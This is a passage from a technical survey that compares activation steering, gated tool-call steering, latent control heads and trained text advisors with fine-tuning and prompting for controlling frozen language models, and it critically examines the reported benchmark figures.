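The tie depends on counting the three datasets equally. FindTask, in which people direct a helper to objects in a kitchen, has 5% of the test turns but a third of the weight in the average. If every turn counts equally, fine-tuning leads 46.5% to 41.2%.

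The sidecar's large lead on FindTask also comes mostly from one failed fine-tuning run. Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni scored 25.0% there, barely above its untrained score of 23.7%, while the other two fine-tuned models scored about 45%. Excluding that model-dataset pair, fine-tuning averages 49.3% across the other eight pairs and Latent-IM averages 46.7%. The sidecar still leads on FindTask with the other two models, by about four and seven turns out of 156.

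Avsian and colleagues did only modest fine-tuning. They trained each model on at most 1,000 pairs of context and human response, using text without audio or move labels, and kept the final weights without checking earlier ones. The steering vectors came from a MapTask training set of 8,876 labelled turns. A stronger fine-tuning baseline would be a model trained on all of these turns to write the move before the response, as the system of Hosseini-Asl and colleagues did with its dialogue actions. Even without these advantages, fine-tuning outperformed the sidecar on MapTask. The sidecar did better on FindTask, which had only 486 training turns, so vectors from a larger dataset may help when examples are scarce.

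Prompt control is a weak substitute for a sidecar that sends text, because a language model, rather than the trained controller, chose the move that was written into the prompt. When Avsian and colleagues tested such choosers separately, GPT-4o picked the human's move 42% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B 39%, compared with 60% for the trained controller. The low score for prompt control therefore reflects poor choices as well as any weakness of written instructions. Avsian and colleagues do not report an experiment that separates the two by writing the trained controller's choice into the prompt.

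None of these scores is high. On MapTask, always choosing the most common move would match the human 47% of the time, more than either system did. Across the datasets, it would match 42% of the time on average. Fine-tuning also came closer to the humans' wording, as expected, since it was trained to imitate it. Its average BLEU score, which measures overlapping word sequences, was 25.1, against 14.4 for Latent-IM.

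### The classifier behind the scores

All the accuracy figures for generated responses rely on Qwen2.5-72B, which classified each response by move. On real human turns, its labels matched the dataset's 77% to 82% of the time. On 500 generated responses, they matched the majority label from three human annotators 73.9% of the time. Agreement was lowest, at 67.8%, on FindTask, the only dataset where the sidecar leads. Some of the disagreement comes from ambiguous responses. When all three annotators chose the same label, the classifier's label matched theirs 90.5% of the time.

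Avsian and colleagues also ranked seven generation methods, once by the classifier's labels and once by the annotators'. The rank correlation was 0.96, so only two adjacent methods swapped places between the rankings. The classifier is therefore reliable enough to show that steering beats no steering, but not to confirm a difference of 0.3 points.

The sidecar's layers and strengths were chosen using the same classifier, so Latent-IM was tuned to the scorer in a way that fine-tuning was not. Given the human check, this is unlikely to explain the whole gain, but it could easily account for a point or two.

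### What the controller reads

The controller's memory contributes little to its 60% accuracy in choosing moves. A simple classifier that read only the activations for the latest turn, with no stored state, averaged 58% and did slightly better than the controller on MapTask. Replacing the controller's recurrent design with other kinds of network made almost no difference on MapTask. Avsian and colleagues conclude that the frozen model has already gathered the relevant history by the time the controller reads its activations. This fits Sofroniew and colleagues' finding that Claude reconstructed emotions from the context as needed. Memory helped only on FindTask, where it raised accuracy from 50% to 58%, or about 12 more correct turns.

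It is less clear how much the deep layers contribute. Avsian and colleagues also trained a classifier on the vectors the model assigns to individual words before any layer has processed them, and it reached 57%. So most of what predicts the next move in these conversations seems to be in the words themselves, with the network's processing adding a few points.

The remaining errors come partly from human disagreement. When asked "do you see what I mean", one follower said yes and another asked a question. Where people varied this much, the best possible accuracy was 49%, and the controller reached 46%.

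Copying people also isn't always the best way to do the task. One follower said "Uh-huh" when told to walk to some Roman baths, and only mentioned at the next instruction that the map showed none. A controller that checked immediately would have helped the instruction giver more, but its move would have counted as an error because it differed from the follower's. Avsian and colleagues propose choosing moves by their likely effect on the task. The same vectors could then produce the chosen moves.

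### Easy to predict, hard to produce

Replies are among the easiest moves to predict, because three quarters of followers answer a yes-or-no question with a reply. Yet the reply vector produced a reply only 14% of the time, while the query vector produced a query 99% of the time. When Avsian and colleagues gave the controller better information about when replies occur, its precision on replies rose from 0.53 to 0.64, but the full system did not improve.

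They attribute the failure to the similarity between the reply and acknowledgement vectors, but the definition of a reply may explain as much of it. "Yeah" is a reply after a question and an acknowledgement after an instruction. The classifier's instructions rule out a reply when the giver has just made a statement, so no vector could succeed there, whatever it made the model write. The 14% is therefore weak evidence about the limits of steering, though the gate should still leave replies alone.

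A behaviour can sometimes be detected in a model's activations but not produced by steering them, even when the definition of the behaviour is not the cause. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) examines medical questions that a model usually answered correctly but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A classifier on the activations could tell these failures from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy, only five points above always guessing the more common kind. None of the 29 steering settings Liu tried for correcting the failures changed accuracy reliably. The direction that marked these failures overlapped heavily with a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones, and steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The activations were still somewhat useful for deciding which answers to withhold.

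*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) proposes a test that developers can run before steering. The test applies the model's output layer directly to the activations at an intermediate layer and measures how often the correct word ranks first. Across 24 concepts, the highest score at any layer predicted how well steering worked, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. At layer 15 of Gemma-2-2B, a trained nonlinear reader could recover more than 70% of the answers from the activations, but the output layer recovered none and adding a steering vector had no effect.

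Billa tested single-word answers, so the rule may not extend to whole tasks. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that made models perform a task with over 90% accuracy, even though decoding those vectors through the output layer gave only incoherent words. The paper attributes this to the vectors acting as instructions to compute something rather than containing the answer. A developer therefore has to test a vector on generated text, whatever a reading of the activations suggests.

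Adjusting the steering strength while the model runs doesn't make up for a poor direction. In *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models*, a feedback loop measured how far a model's preference for the correct answer was from a requested level, then raised or lowered the strength. On humanities questions, the best method reached 46 of 48 targets when the directions came from the same questions it was steering, each paired with an altered copy, but 8 of 48 with fixed directions averaged over other questions. A deployed sidecar normally has only fixed directions, because the messages it handles are new.

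### Tool calls

Deciding whether to call a tool, such as a calculator or a search engine, is simpler than picking a conversational move, and the work on it includes another direct comparison with fine-tuning. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *ASA* that a linear classifier on the activations of small Qwen models could separate requests that needed a tool from those that didn't almost without error, but the models themselves called no tool in more than 80% of the cases that needed one.

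The controller identifies the kind of request (code, mathematics, search or translation) and estimates the probability that the request needs a tool. It adds a "tool" vector if the probability is high, subtracts the vector if the probability is low, and otherwise does nothing. It acts once, on the last token of the prompt. The table gives results for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that accounts for both missed and false tool calls.

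| Method | Called a tool when needed | Called a tool when not needed | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 11% | 15% | 0.18 |
| Steering with the gate | 35% | 5% | 0.50 |
| Steering without the gate | 36% | 50% | 0.39 |
| LoRA, rank 16 | 58% | 46% | 0.57 |

Fine-tuning made more of the necessary calls, but it also made false calls on nearly half of the other requests. A rate that high isn't inherent in fine-tuning, because a quantised version of LoRA made false calls only 12% of the time and had an F1 of 0.47. The comparison between steering with and without the gate is more informative, because it shows that the vector alone made the model more likely to call tools in general, while the gate distinguished the requests that needed a tool from those that didn't.

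The steered model still missed 65% of the necessary calls, although the classifier recognised nearly all of them. Most of the remaining failures therefore occurred in producing the call. Steering also reduced how often the model named the right tool when it did call one, from 96% to 74%.

Steering can have a stronger effect on other models. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) raised the share of requests that led to a tool call from 7% to 82% by increasing the steering strength. The vector controlled whether the model called a tool, but the model still chose which one, and 99% of its calls on school mathematics problems still went to the calculator. The steering direction should be one that predicts whether the model will call a tool, rather than whether the request needs one. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*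 (2026) steered along such a direction and could reverse mistaken decisions both to call a tool and not to call one.

### Leaving the action to ordinary code

A program can avoid the problem of production by carrying out the decision itself. Like the sidecars above, *Multi-Head Latent Control* reads a frozen model's activations, but it adds no vector. Its *capability head* reads the final layer while the model writes an answer and estimates whether the model is good enough for the task. If the estimate is below 0.8, the program passes the task to a stronger model. Otherwise, the *resolution head*, which reads a middle layer, scores three alternatives to answering: asking for more information, calling a tool and declining. The program takes the highest-scoring alternative if its score exceeds 0.5 and otherwise keeps the answer.

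The savings are largest on long tasks, where the program can decide again at every step. On AndroidWorld, a set of tasks on a simulated phone, a model with 4 billion parameters succeeded 47% of the time and one with 32 billion succeeded 58% of the time. Together they succeeded 60% of the time, and the bill for the large model fell from $2.70 to $0.25. A second pair of models cut the bill from $1.49 to $0.21 but scored 56%, three points less than its large model alone. These costs exclude the small model because it runs on the user's own machine. On six other benchmarks, covering subjects such as charts, mathematics and general knowledge, the bill fell by 27% to 53% and the average score stayed within three points of the large model's.

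When2Call tests the choice between answering, asking, calling a tool and declining. On this benchmark, the resolution head raised a 2-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 52.7% to 65.1% and its F1 from 37.3 to 49.0 out of 100. Two larger models that others had fine-tuned on the benchmark had F1 scores of 48.1 and 49.4. The head therefore seems competitive with fine-tuning on this task, but a fair comparison would require fine-tuning the same 2-billion-parameter model.

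The capability head can also control when the model searches the web. On 1,000 trivia questions, the 4-billion-parameter model searched 67 times without the head and answered 29% correctly. With the head, it searched 518 times and answered 76% correctly. The test favours the head, because the head's training data included questions from the same collection. A Gemma model that already searched readily improved much less, from 86% to 92%.

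Asking the model to judge itself worked badly. *Multi-Head Latent Control* tested this by instructing a 9-billion-parameter model not to answer when it was unsure, so that a larger model could take over. The smaller model held back on 4 of 1,581 tasks of finding items on a screen and 28 of 1,000 knowledge questions, and scores barely moved from 47% and 71%. With the capability head, the pair reached 64% and 78%. The gap is wide, although the paper tested only one simple instruction, and a better prompt or a newer model might do better.

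By default, the capability head runs only after the small model has finished its answer, so that work is wasted whenever the large model takes over. A head trained on the first 200 tokens allows an earlier decision but is somewhat less accurate. It ranked a good answer above a bad one 80% of the time, compared with 86% for a head that uses the full answer.

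## Control through written advice

A company that rents its generator as a text service can't steer activations, but it can run a sidecar that adds text to the prompt. For the support assistant, this could be an advisor that reads the latest complaint and adds a line such as "apologise for the delay, but not for the price". Written advice can express this distinction more precisely than a choice among five conversational moves, which can't express it at all. The generator may ignore or misinterpret the advice, so the advisor has to learn what kind of advice its generator follows.

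### Hints from a small model

*Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2023) describes an early advisor for ChatGPT and other models that outsiders could use only through text. The advisor was a version of the language model T5 with at most 750 million parameters. For each input, it wrote a short hint, either a list of keywords for a news summary or the next dialogue acts for a travel conversation.

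The advisor first learned to imitate hints that the researchers had taken from reference answers. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for hints that improved ChatGPT's output. On MultiWOZ, the share of conversations in which the system answered every request rose from 44.1% without hints to 66.5% after imitation and 82.2% after reinforcement learning. GPT-2 scored 70.1% on the same measure after Hosseini-Asl and colleagues fine-tuned it on 8,438 annotated conversations, compared with the 80 used to train the advisor.

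ChatGPT is far larger than GPT-2, so this isn't an equal comparison of advice and fine-tuning. The advisor also needed more data than the figure of 80 suggests, because its reinforcement learning ran for 52,000 episodes with four ChatGPT replies scored in each, about 200,000 in total. The hints did not bring ChatGPT's wording any closer to the human replies.

### How an advisor learns from results

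Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, did without the example hints and let the advisor write whatever it liked. The frozen generator answers with the advice in its prompt, a program scores the answer, and reinforcement learning updates only the advisor. The advisor writes several pieces of advice for each input, and training compares their scores $R_i$ with one another:

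$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R}.$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the average score and $\sigma_R$ is the standard deviation. Training makes advice with a positive $A_i$ more probable and advice with a negative $A_i$ less probable. Suppose the advisor writes eight pieces of advice about one complaint, and two of the resulting replies satisfy the customer. The two successful pieces get $A = 1.73$ and the other six get $-0.58$. If all eight replies fail, or all succeed, that complaint provides no training signal.

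The method has three forms. In the two-step form, the advisor reads the input and writes advice, then the generator answers. In the three-step form, the generator makes a first attempt, the advisor comments on it, and the generator revises. This makes the advisor's task easier because it has a concrete attempt to check, but the generator has to run twice. In the multi-turn form, for agents that act over many steps, the advisor gives advice at the start and again every few steps, after reading the agent's actions and their results. Asawa and colleagues used an interval of five steps.

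They also tried letting the agent decide when to ask for advice, but strong models rarely asked. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) got agents to ask, usually once per task. This may be because their prompts urged the agent to consult the advisor at least once.

### Compared with training the generator

Asawa and colleagues compared advice directly with fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B, a generator whose weights they could change. The task was to translate sentences into English from Kalamang, a language with very little written material. In one run they trained the generator by reinforcement learning, and in the other they froze it and trained a 3-billion-parameter advisor, less than half the generator's size. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures how closely the characters of a translation match those of a reference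 translation.

Polezhaev and colleagues make another comparison using MuSiQue questions that require an agent to combine facts from two to four passages. Their advisor and generator each have 4 billion parameters.

| Task | No advice | Trained advisor | Generator trained directly | Share of the gain the advisor recovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalamang translation (chrF) | 31.17 | 38.98 | 42.38 | 70% |
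| MuSiQue, passages supplied (% correct) | 21.56 | 46.88 | 49.69 | 90% |

Fine-tuning the generator worked better than advising it in both comparisons, though on MuSiQue the gap is about one standard error. On Kalamang, both systems were still improving when training stopped. The fine-tuned generator had gained quickly and then slowed, while the advised one was improving steadily, so longer training might narrow the gap. A larger advisor might also narrow it. The test set had only 50 sentences. The advised system runs two models per sentence, while the fine-tuned system runs one.

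The Kalamang result may also overstate how much *advice* can do. Polezhaev and colleagues warn that if a task takes one step, the reward may train the advisor to solve it and tell the generator to copy the answer. Translating a sentence is such a task, and nothing in the reward discourages the advisor from supplying the translation. Asawa and colleagues give an example of trained advice for another task, writing a very short book review, and the advice includes a finished review. They don't report how well the 3-billion-parameter advisor translates on its own, which would show how much of the translating it was doing.

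A developer who has the weights can combine fine-tuning with an advisor. Polezhaev and colleagues trained the MuSiQue generator until it stopped improving, froze it, and trained a new advisor for it. Accuracy rose from 49.69% to 63.56%. The advisor they had trained with the original generator added only two points, so it seems that much of what an advisor learns is specific to one generator's weaknesses. The combined system has twice as many parameters as the generator alone, so a single trained model of 8 billion parameters would have been a fairer comparison.

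### Advice for stronger models

Asawa and colleagues estimate that a typical training run for an advisor takes 32,000 calls to its generator, which would cost thousands of dollars with a top model. They instead trained their advisors with cheap generators, then attached the unchanged advisors to stronger generators.

An advisor trained with GPT-4.1 mini raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on tax calculations from 67.2% to 85.6%. The test had only 25 cases, all from the easiest level of the benchmark, so the gain amounts to fewer than five additional correct answers.

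Another advisor learned to make coding agents work faster. An agent that failed to fix the bug earned nothing, and one that fixed it in $n$ steps earned

$$R = 0.5 + 0.5 \cdot \frac{40 - n}{40},$$

so a fix in 20 steps earned 0.75 and one in 10 steps earned 0.875. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the generator used in training, the average fell from 19.1 steps to 14.4. With Gemini 3 Pro it fell from 31.7 to 26.3, and neither model fixed fewer bugs. The paper's abstract gives a reduction of 24.6% for Gemini 3 Pro, but that figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The reduction for Gemini 3 Pro is 17%. All the bugs came from one software library, and the advisor's tips, such as searching files for a term instead of listing folders, may partly reflect how that library is organised.

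Advice helps less when the generator already knows what the advisor has learned. In Kalamang translation, an advisor raised GPT-4o mini's score by 12.7 points but GPT-5's by only 1.6, from 46.2 to 47.8. Training an advisor on MATH-500, a set of competition math problems, did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results. Asawa and colleagues conclude that the advisor must be able to learn something the generator doesn't know. Models newer than GPT-5 may benefit even less on similar tasks.

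Advice also transfers between companies' models, which a steering vector can't do. The coding advisor trained with Gemini shortened GPT-5's runs from 8.1 steps to 7.1, and the translation advisor trained with GPT-4o mini raised Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 40.2 to 45.1. Polezhaev and colleagues' advisor raised the accuracy of three larger generators by 9 to 13 points with the passages supplied. When the agent had to search Wikipedia, advisors trained for that setting added 1 to 6 points.

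Results on new tasks are more mixed. Polezhaev and colleagues trained an advisor on Wikipedia questions and tested it with Qwen3.8-27B, a larger model it had not trained with. The advisor raised the model's success on simulated retail customer service from 50.3% to 58.1%. An advisor trained with supplied passages lowered the same model's success on difficult web searches from 48.8% to 44.5%.

The generator's weights never change, so it can't forget anything, and a developer can restore the original system by removing the advisor. But an advisor trained for one task could give the generator bad advice on another. Asawa and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-4o mini an advisor that had learned only how long different users like their reviews to be, and its accuracy on MATH-500 stayed about the same. GPT-5 mini's scores also didn't fall on tests of mathematics, Kalamang or coding. These tests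 didn't include a fine-tuned generator, so they don't show that fine-tuning would have done worse.

### Untrained advisors and bad timing

An untrained advisor can hurt performance. In each row of the table, the untrained advisor is the same small Qwen model before training. The figures are percentages of tasks done correctly. BFCL-v3 tests tool use over several turns.

| Generator and task | No advice | Untrained advisor | Trained advisor |
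|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, tax | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, fixing bugs quickly | 61.2 | 52.6 | 61.2 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, BFCL-v3 | 57.8 | 56.1 | 67.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, BFCL-v3 | 54.9 | 54.2 | 63.1 |
| Kimi K3, MuSiQue | 38.6 | 34.4 | 51.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, MuSiQue | 21.6 | 23.3 | 46.9 |

The first two rows come from Asawa and colleagues, the next two from *AdviSD* (Agrawal, Cui and colleagues, 2026), and the last two from Polezhaev and colleagues. The losses on BFCL-v3 were small, and the weakest generator gained slightly. But GPT-4.1 mini lost almost 13 points because it revised its tax calculations in response to poor comments.

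A more capable advisor doesn't always help. When Polezhaev and colleagues had Kimi K3 advise a second copy of itself on MuSiQue, accuracy fell from 38.6% to 30.2%, whereas the trained advisor, a far smaller model, raised it to 51.0%. On BFCL-v3, however, Gemini and Claude each did somewhat better with advice from an untrained copy of itself. A developer therefore has to test a strong model on the task to know whether its advice will be useful.

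The timing of advice also matters. In one MuSiQue test with a single piece of advice per task, Qwen3-4B answered 17.8% of questions correctly when the advice came at step 3 and 30.9% when it came at step 4. Polezhaev and colleagues could explain some timing effects but not others. One they could explain occurs in simulated airline service, where advice at step 2 can stop the agent from pursuing the wrong booking, while advice at step 3 may come too late.

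The advisor that Agrawal and colleagues trained chooses before every response whether to advise or stay silent. Their training method also tries to ignore advice that makes no difference. Suppose an agent always searches for flights competently but sometimes guesses a passenger's identification number. Better advice about the search won't change the result, while advice to look up the number will. After a failed task, another model proposes corrections to the advice. The advisor then computes how much its original advice changed the probability it assigns to the generator's actual response $y$, which has $T$ tokens:

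$$d = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\log \pi(y_t \mid \text{advice}, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid \text{no advice}, y_{<t})\Big].$$

When the advisor gave advice, it learns from a correction only if $d$ is far enough from zero, whether positive or negative. Although $d$ is the advisor's own prediction and not a measurement of the generator, it works as a filter. Advisors trained this way scored 4.2 to 6.4 points higher on BFCL-v3 than advisors trained only on final results. Learning from an equal number of randomly chosen corrections gave much smaller gains.

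### Advice from a fixed list

An advisor that writes free text can go wrong in many ways. In *Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation*, Koyluoglu (2026) restricts the advisor to filling in a JSON object, a set of named fields, with most values chosen from fixed lists. One field holds an overall strategy, such as extracting figures from tables in company filings. Another holds specific instructions, such as covering every company named in the question. A program converts the object to text and adds it to the generator's prompt.

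The lists come from the generator's mistakes. A strong model describes what went wrong in each failed training task, and Koyluoglu groups the descriptions into strategies and instructions. The frozen generator then attempts every training task under every strategy, and the best-scoring strategy becomes the label for that task. Ties usually go to adding no strategy, so that the advisor doesn't learn to interfere needlessly. A teacher model that can see the correct answers and all the attempts fills in the fields that need judgement. The advisor then learns by imitation to produce the completed form from the task alone.

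| Test | Generator | No advice | With advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierFinance, grading points met | Samaya's research agent | 52.9% | 56.6% |
| WebShop, exactly correct purchases | Qwen3-4B | 3.8% | 23.2% |
| BIRD, correct database queries | Qwen3-4B | 40.0% | 43.1% |
| ExpertLongBench, checklist items covered | Qwen3-4B | 49.7% | 54.5% |

On FrontierFinance, a set of 220 financial research questions, the advised agent cost $1.14 per question, compared with $1.81 for the agent's high-effort mode, which scored 56.0%. The advised agent's lead of 0.6 points over that mode could be chance, because each figure in the table comes from a single evaluation. The labels were expensive because they required running four strategies on 1,819 training questions, or about 7,300 runs at roughly a dollar each. Koyluoglu helped create the benchmark and works for Samaya, which built the agent.

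The small generator often failed to select the right size or colour, and most of the WebShop gain comes from advice that told it exactly which button to click. Those instructions alone raised its success rate to 19.4%. They repeat values already stated in the shopping request, which a short hand-written rule can extract without a trained advisor. A general reminder to check all the option buttons didn't help.

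On BIRD, where the generator writes database queries, the advice produced a net gain of 33 correct answers out of 1,074 questions. It turned 72 correct answers into wrong ones, so it must have corrected about 105. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on simple questions and fell by 4.2 on the hardest. The advisor could not see how the database was organised, so it had to guess which tables a question needed. The generator also sometimes followed an instruction that didn't apply. The gain on ExpertLongBench, a set of long specialist documents, came almost entirely from two of the six tasks that Koyluoglu used.

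### Fresh advice or one good prompt

An advisor adds a model call to every request, or several in a long task, which is worthwhile only if different inputs need different advice. Koyluoglu's finance results give reason to doubt that they do. In the setting where Samaya normally runs the agent, the agent met 45.4% of the grading points without advice and 52.6% with the advisor's advice. It met 51.7% when given the same strategy for every question, which was to extract figures from filing tables. A fixed addition to the prompt therefore produced most of the improvement.

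*RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) avoids the extra calls. It trains a 9-billion-parameter model to read ten of a generator's attempts at a task and write one prompt for all future questions. The generator then runs alone, so this is automated prompting and not a sidecar. On a collection of puzzles, the prompts raised accuracy by 16.8 points to 51.6%, while accuracy was 44.8% with prompts written by GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model.

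Asawa and colleagues found the opposite on their tasks. GEPA, a program that improves a prompt by trial and error, gave no benefit on Kalamang and lowered GPT-4.1 mini's tax score to 58.4%. The clearest evidence for fresh advice came from a task in which the generator wrote reviews for 100 people who each preferred a different length. The generator scored 0.62 out of 1 without help, 0.63 with everyone's preference listed in the prompt, and 0.85 with an advisor that had learned the preferences from scores alone. But if a developer already knows the preferences, a program that inserts only the current user's preference into the prompt would probably work at least as well.

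### Whether an advisor keeps a state

In the general form, a sidecar carries a state from one turn to the next, $z_t = f(z_{t-1}, x_t)$, and derives its signal from that state. Koyluoglu's advisor reads the task once, before the agent begins, and carries no state forward. The two-step advisor of Asawa and colleagues also carries no state forward. Its weights encode each user's taste, so if someone who liked ten-word reviews starts to want long ones, the advice stays the same until a developer retrains the advisor. The support assistant's tension score, by contrast, changes with every message.

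In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small models to advise coding agents every five or ten steps. The advisor reads the agent's record of work and all its own earlier advice. When the record grows too long, the program cuts steps from the middle, so the earlier advice can preserve a conclusion about work the advisor can no longer see. The trained advisors raised six agents' solve rates on software problems by 5.6 to 16.0 percentage points. These gains reflect the advisor as a whole, so they don't show how much access to its earlier advice contributed.

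Agrawal and colleagues' advisor also rereads its earlier advice, but the program shows each piece to the generator for only one response and then leaves it out of the conversation. The advisor can therefore consult advice that the generator can no longer see, as the host in Hangman can consult a private note.

That memory holds only what the advisor recommended. The coding advisor's memory also holds an estimate of the agent's condition, because Gandhi and colleagues have the advisor report the errors it has found and whether the agent is on track. A developer could read or edit those assessments, so this comes close to a full state model. But no fixed rule carries an assessment forward. The advisor assesses the agent again each time and may disregard its earlier assessments, whereas a change to the tension score always affects the next score. Agrawal and colleagues' advisor could keep a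 similar state by writing a short status note before each piece of advice and passing it to the next turn. Memory added little when Latent-IM chose conversational moves, but it might help more over a hundred steps of programming, where the advisor needs a record of which suggestions have failed.

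## What each method costs in coherence and other abilities

Written advice, steering and fine-tuning can each make the support assistant calmer and at the same time vaguer, less accurate or less careful.

The worst figures for steering come from Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*. They steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from double spacing to imitating Marie Curie, and compared its replies with those of two prompted models. An AI judge scored each reply out of 100. For relevance to the question, steered replies averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the prompted models. For coherence, they averaged 49.3, compared with about 88.

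A careful developer would probably see less damage than this. The averages cover all trials, which seem to include very high steering strengths that reduced coherence almost to zero. Bas and Novak also steered at the same layer for all 50 behaviours. They describe fine-tuning as a third method in the comparison but report no results for it.

The damage also depended on the behaviour. Steering made Llama express personality traits slightly more clearly than prompting the same model did (90.8 against 87.9), but it was far less effective at making the model imitate public figures (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change the manner of a reply but can't supply facts about a public figure, such as details of Marie Curie's life. Mood is therefore one of the easier things for a sidecar to control.

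### Why a strong vector spoils the text

A fixed vector pushes equally hard at every token, but only a few tokens decide the tone of a calm reply, for example where it could say "I'm sorry" or "You should have". The vector also acts on the order number and the delivery date, where it can only do harm. If it changes one of those tokens, the generator conditions the rest of the reply on the mistake.

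A large vector also crowds out everything else. Most current language models rescale the activations to a standard length before each layer uses them. Suppose the vector $v$ is as long as the original activations $h$ and at right angles to them. Then

$$\lVert h + \alpha v \rVert = \lVert h \rVert \sqrt{1 + \alpha^2},$$

so rescaling shrinks the original content by a factor of $1/\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$. At a strength of 0.1 the content keeps 99.5% of its size, at 1 it keeps 71%, and at 10 it keeps 10%. Later layers then receive a great deal of "calm" and very little of the customer's complaint. Their training never included such inputs, so they have no reason to handle them well.

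This explains why quality falls steadily as strength rises, while control rises and then falls. Control falls once the model can no longer write coherent sentences, because it then can't express a trait such as calmness. Bas and Novak found this pattern for most behaviours, and doubling a moderate strength made Latent-IM produce fewer of the intended moves.

The peak is hard to predict from the vector. Across the 50 behaviours, the gap between the positive and negative examples had almost no correlation with how well steering worked (−0.045). For a vegan persona, the text stayed coherent at higher strengths when the vector was averaged over more examples, presumably because it contained less noise.

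### Control against quality

Each steering strength gives one point on a graph of text quality against control. At zero strength, the text is good but there is no control. As strength increases, control rises and quality falls, until eventually control falls too. One method is better than another if its curve lies higher, so a fair comparison either holds quality equal or uses a score that penalises poor text.

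AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes the second approach. An AI judge rates how well a reply expresses a concept ($C$), how relevant it is ($I$) and how fluent it is ($F$), each from 0 to 2. The score is the harmonic mean,

$$\frac{3}{1/C + 1/I + 1/F}.$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 0.5 give a score of 1.0, although their ordinary average is 1.5. A zero on any rating makes the score zero. The table shows results for 500 concepts per model. *Steer Like the LLM* (Heyman and Vandeputte, 2026) collects these results from several papers. RePS is the improved training method that Wu, Yu and colleagues proposed for steering.

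| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.71 | not reported |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Fixed vector, difference of averages | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Fixed vector, trained with RePS | 0.61 | 0.89 |

Prompting beat every other method in the table, and the usual method for making a steering vector did very badly. Fine-tuning had only 72 training examples per concept, so its scores are a poor guide to how well it would work with a few thousand conversations. The concepts also came from an automatic analysis of the models' activations, and many were narrower than anything a developer would ask for.

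In *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether that narrowness was the problem. They wrote 72 targets at three levels of detail. A broad target might be to express autonomy, a more specific one to present decisions as one's own choices, and the most specific to use the word "self-authored". An AI judge rated each reply from 0 to 4 on how well it met the target, how well it followed the instructions and how fluent it was. The table shows the harmonic mean of these three ratings, averaged over three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three subject areas.

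| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Prompt | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Prompt with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Fixed vector, difference of averages | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| Fixed vector, trained with RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

For broad traits, steering matched a plain prompt overall, but not a prompt with examples. Replies steered with the RePS vectors expressed the trait more strongly than replies to the plain prompt (2.97 against 2.57), but they followed instructions less well and were less fluent, which cancelled the advantage. For exact wording, the simple vectors barely improved on no steering, and making them stronger often damaged the reply without producing the required word.

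A sidecar rarely needs a vector to insert a particular word, since a prompt or a line of code can do that. The result matters more for instructions such as "apologise for the delay, but not for the price", which depend on details that a "sorry" vector doesn't contain. Xu and colleagues tested only single replies, so they didn't measure how the damage builds up over many turns, as a steered model's earlier replies become part of its input.

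### What people notice

AI judges scored all of these comparisons, so it is unclear whether people would notice the same changes. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people for *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They steered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model towards six emotions at strengths from 0 to 0.35. Participants rated each text from 0 to 7 for every emotion and for how easy it was to understand.

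| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at strength 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 |

People clearly noticed five of the six emotions. But the texts stayed easy to understand only up to a strength of about 0.15, so the right-hand column overstates the control a developer could use. Joy had already passed its peak of 4.63, reached at a strength of 0.30. Steering towards one emotion also strengthened others. Texts steered towards anger seemed more disgusted and sadder, although an automatic emotion classifier mostly failed to detect this.

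The abstract reports a correlation of 0.776 between people's and models' ratings of *quality*, but the calculation in the paper compares ratings of emotion, with eight points for each emotion. For comprehensibility, Diallo and colleagues show that the human and automatic curves begin to fall at about the same strength. This supports using AI judges to find the strength at which text starts to break down, but it gives less support for using them to measure small differences between methods. The study also had no prompted texts for comparison.

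### Steering that varies from token to token

Heyman and Vandeputte tried to make steering behave more like a prompt. They passed the same reply through a model with and without an instruction to flatter the user, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations a lot at the ends of sentences and at points where the reply could turn towards or away from flattery, but barely changed them at many other tokens.

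Their method, Prompt Steering Replacement (PSR), uses the activations to set the strength at each token:

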